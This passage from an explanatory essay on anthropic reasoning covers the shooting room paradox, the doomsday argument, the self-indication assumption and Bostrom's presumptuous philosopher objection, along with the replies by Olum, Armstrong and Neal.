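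McCutcheon attributes the paradox to the *expected* number of players being infinite. It is infinite because each round is ten times as large as the one before and nearly as likely to take place. If players survived each throw with a probability below 1/10, the expected number would be finite and the paradox would disappear.

With a limit of 200 throws, the expected number of players is also finite, but the clash between 90% and 1/36 remains. Averaging the fraction of losers over games gives about 90%, while adding up the players from all games gives 1/36. This version is closer to human history, since the population presumably can't grow forever. If humanity multiplies until some catastrophe, most people will live near the end, even if each generation's risk is small. But a generation that knew its risk to be 1/36 would have no reason to revise it upwards. The doomsday argument is harder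 for us to dismiss because we don't know our own generation's risk.

### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA handles the shooting room and the doomsday argument well, but it has a drawback. In Bostrom's best-known objection to it, physicists in the year 2100 have two remaining theories of the universe, which they consider equally plausible. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the larger universe a trillion times as likely.

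The philosopher wouldn't change his mind after the experiment either. Suppose it favours the smaller universe and has only a one-in-a-million chance of giving the wrong result. The odds in favour of the larger universe would fall from a trillion to one to a million to one, and he would conclude that the experiment had gone wrong. SIA also implies that the universe is certainly infinite if there was any prior chance that it was. Bostrom thinks that scientists have to investigate this and that it can't be settled by reasoning alone.

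In the doomsday argument, learning one's birth rank cancels the extra weight SIA gives to hypotheses with more observers. That can't happen here, because we know roughly how many humans came before us but not our rank among all observers in the universe.

Olum is willing to side with the philosopher. If both kinds of universe existed and we didn't know which we were in, everybody would agree that we were probably in a large one. He thinks we should reason the same way when only one of the two exists. Most of the possible people who followed this advice would be right, so it is sound if we count errors by person, but the philosopher would be wrong half the time if we count by world.

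Olum also suggests that very large universes may deserve a lower prior. He imagines a stranger who promises to give you $10 tomorrow if you give him a dollar today. You would probably refuse, and you would still refuse if he promised $10 million. So you must think the promise becomes less believable at least as fast as the payment grows. If theories likewise become less believable in proportion to the number of observers they imply, their lower prior cancels the extra weight SIA gives them, and the physicists still need to run their experiment.

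If we applied the penalty for large universes to long human histories too, the doomsday argument would return, because the odds of 1 to 19 for the smaller total would become 1,000 to 19 before we considered SIA or our birth rank. Olum would need a reason to penalise large universes but not large human populations. He could say that we estimate humanity's prospects from known threats but have nothing comparable for estimating the size of the universe. It is less clear why the penalty for a universe should be just large enough.

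Armstrong again asks what the philosopher wants from his bets. If he cares only about his own winnings, he should bet at even odds. If he wants to maximise everybody's total winnings, he should accept odds of up to a trillion to one, assuming that the larger universe contains a trillion philosophers like him who will all make the same bet. This makes his behaviour less absurd. The physicists, however, wanted to know which theory is true, and they could reasonably say that his charitable aims are irrelevant to that question.

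Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, argue that Olum's defence fails, but that a better theory of how observers should reason still allows us to reject the doomsday argument. Neal finds that combining SSA with SIA gives reasonable answers about doomsday and Sleeping Beauty but seems to go wrong about the presumptuous philosopher, while SSA without SIA does the reverse.
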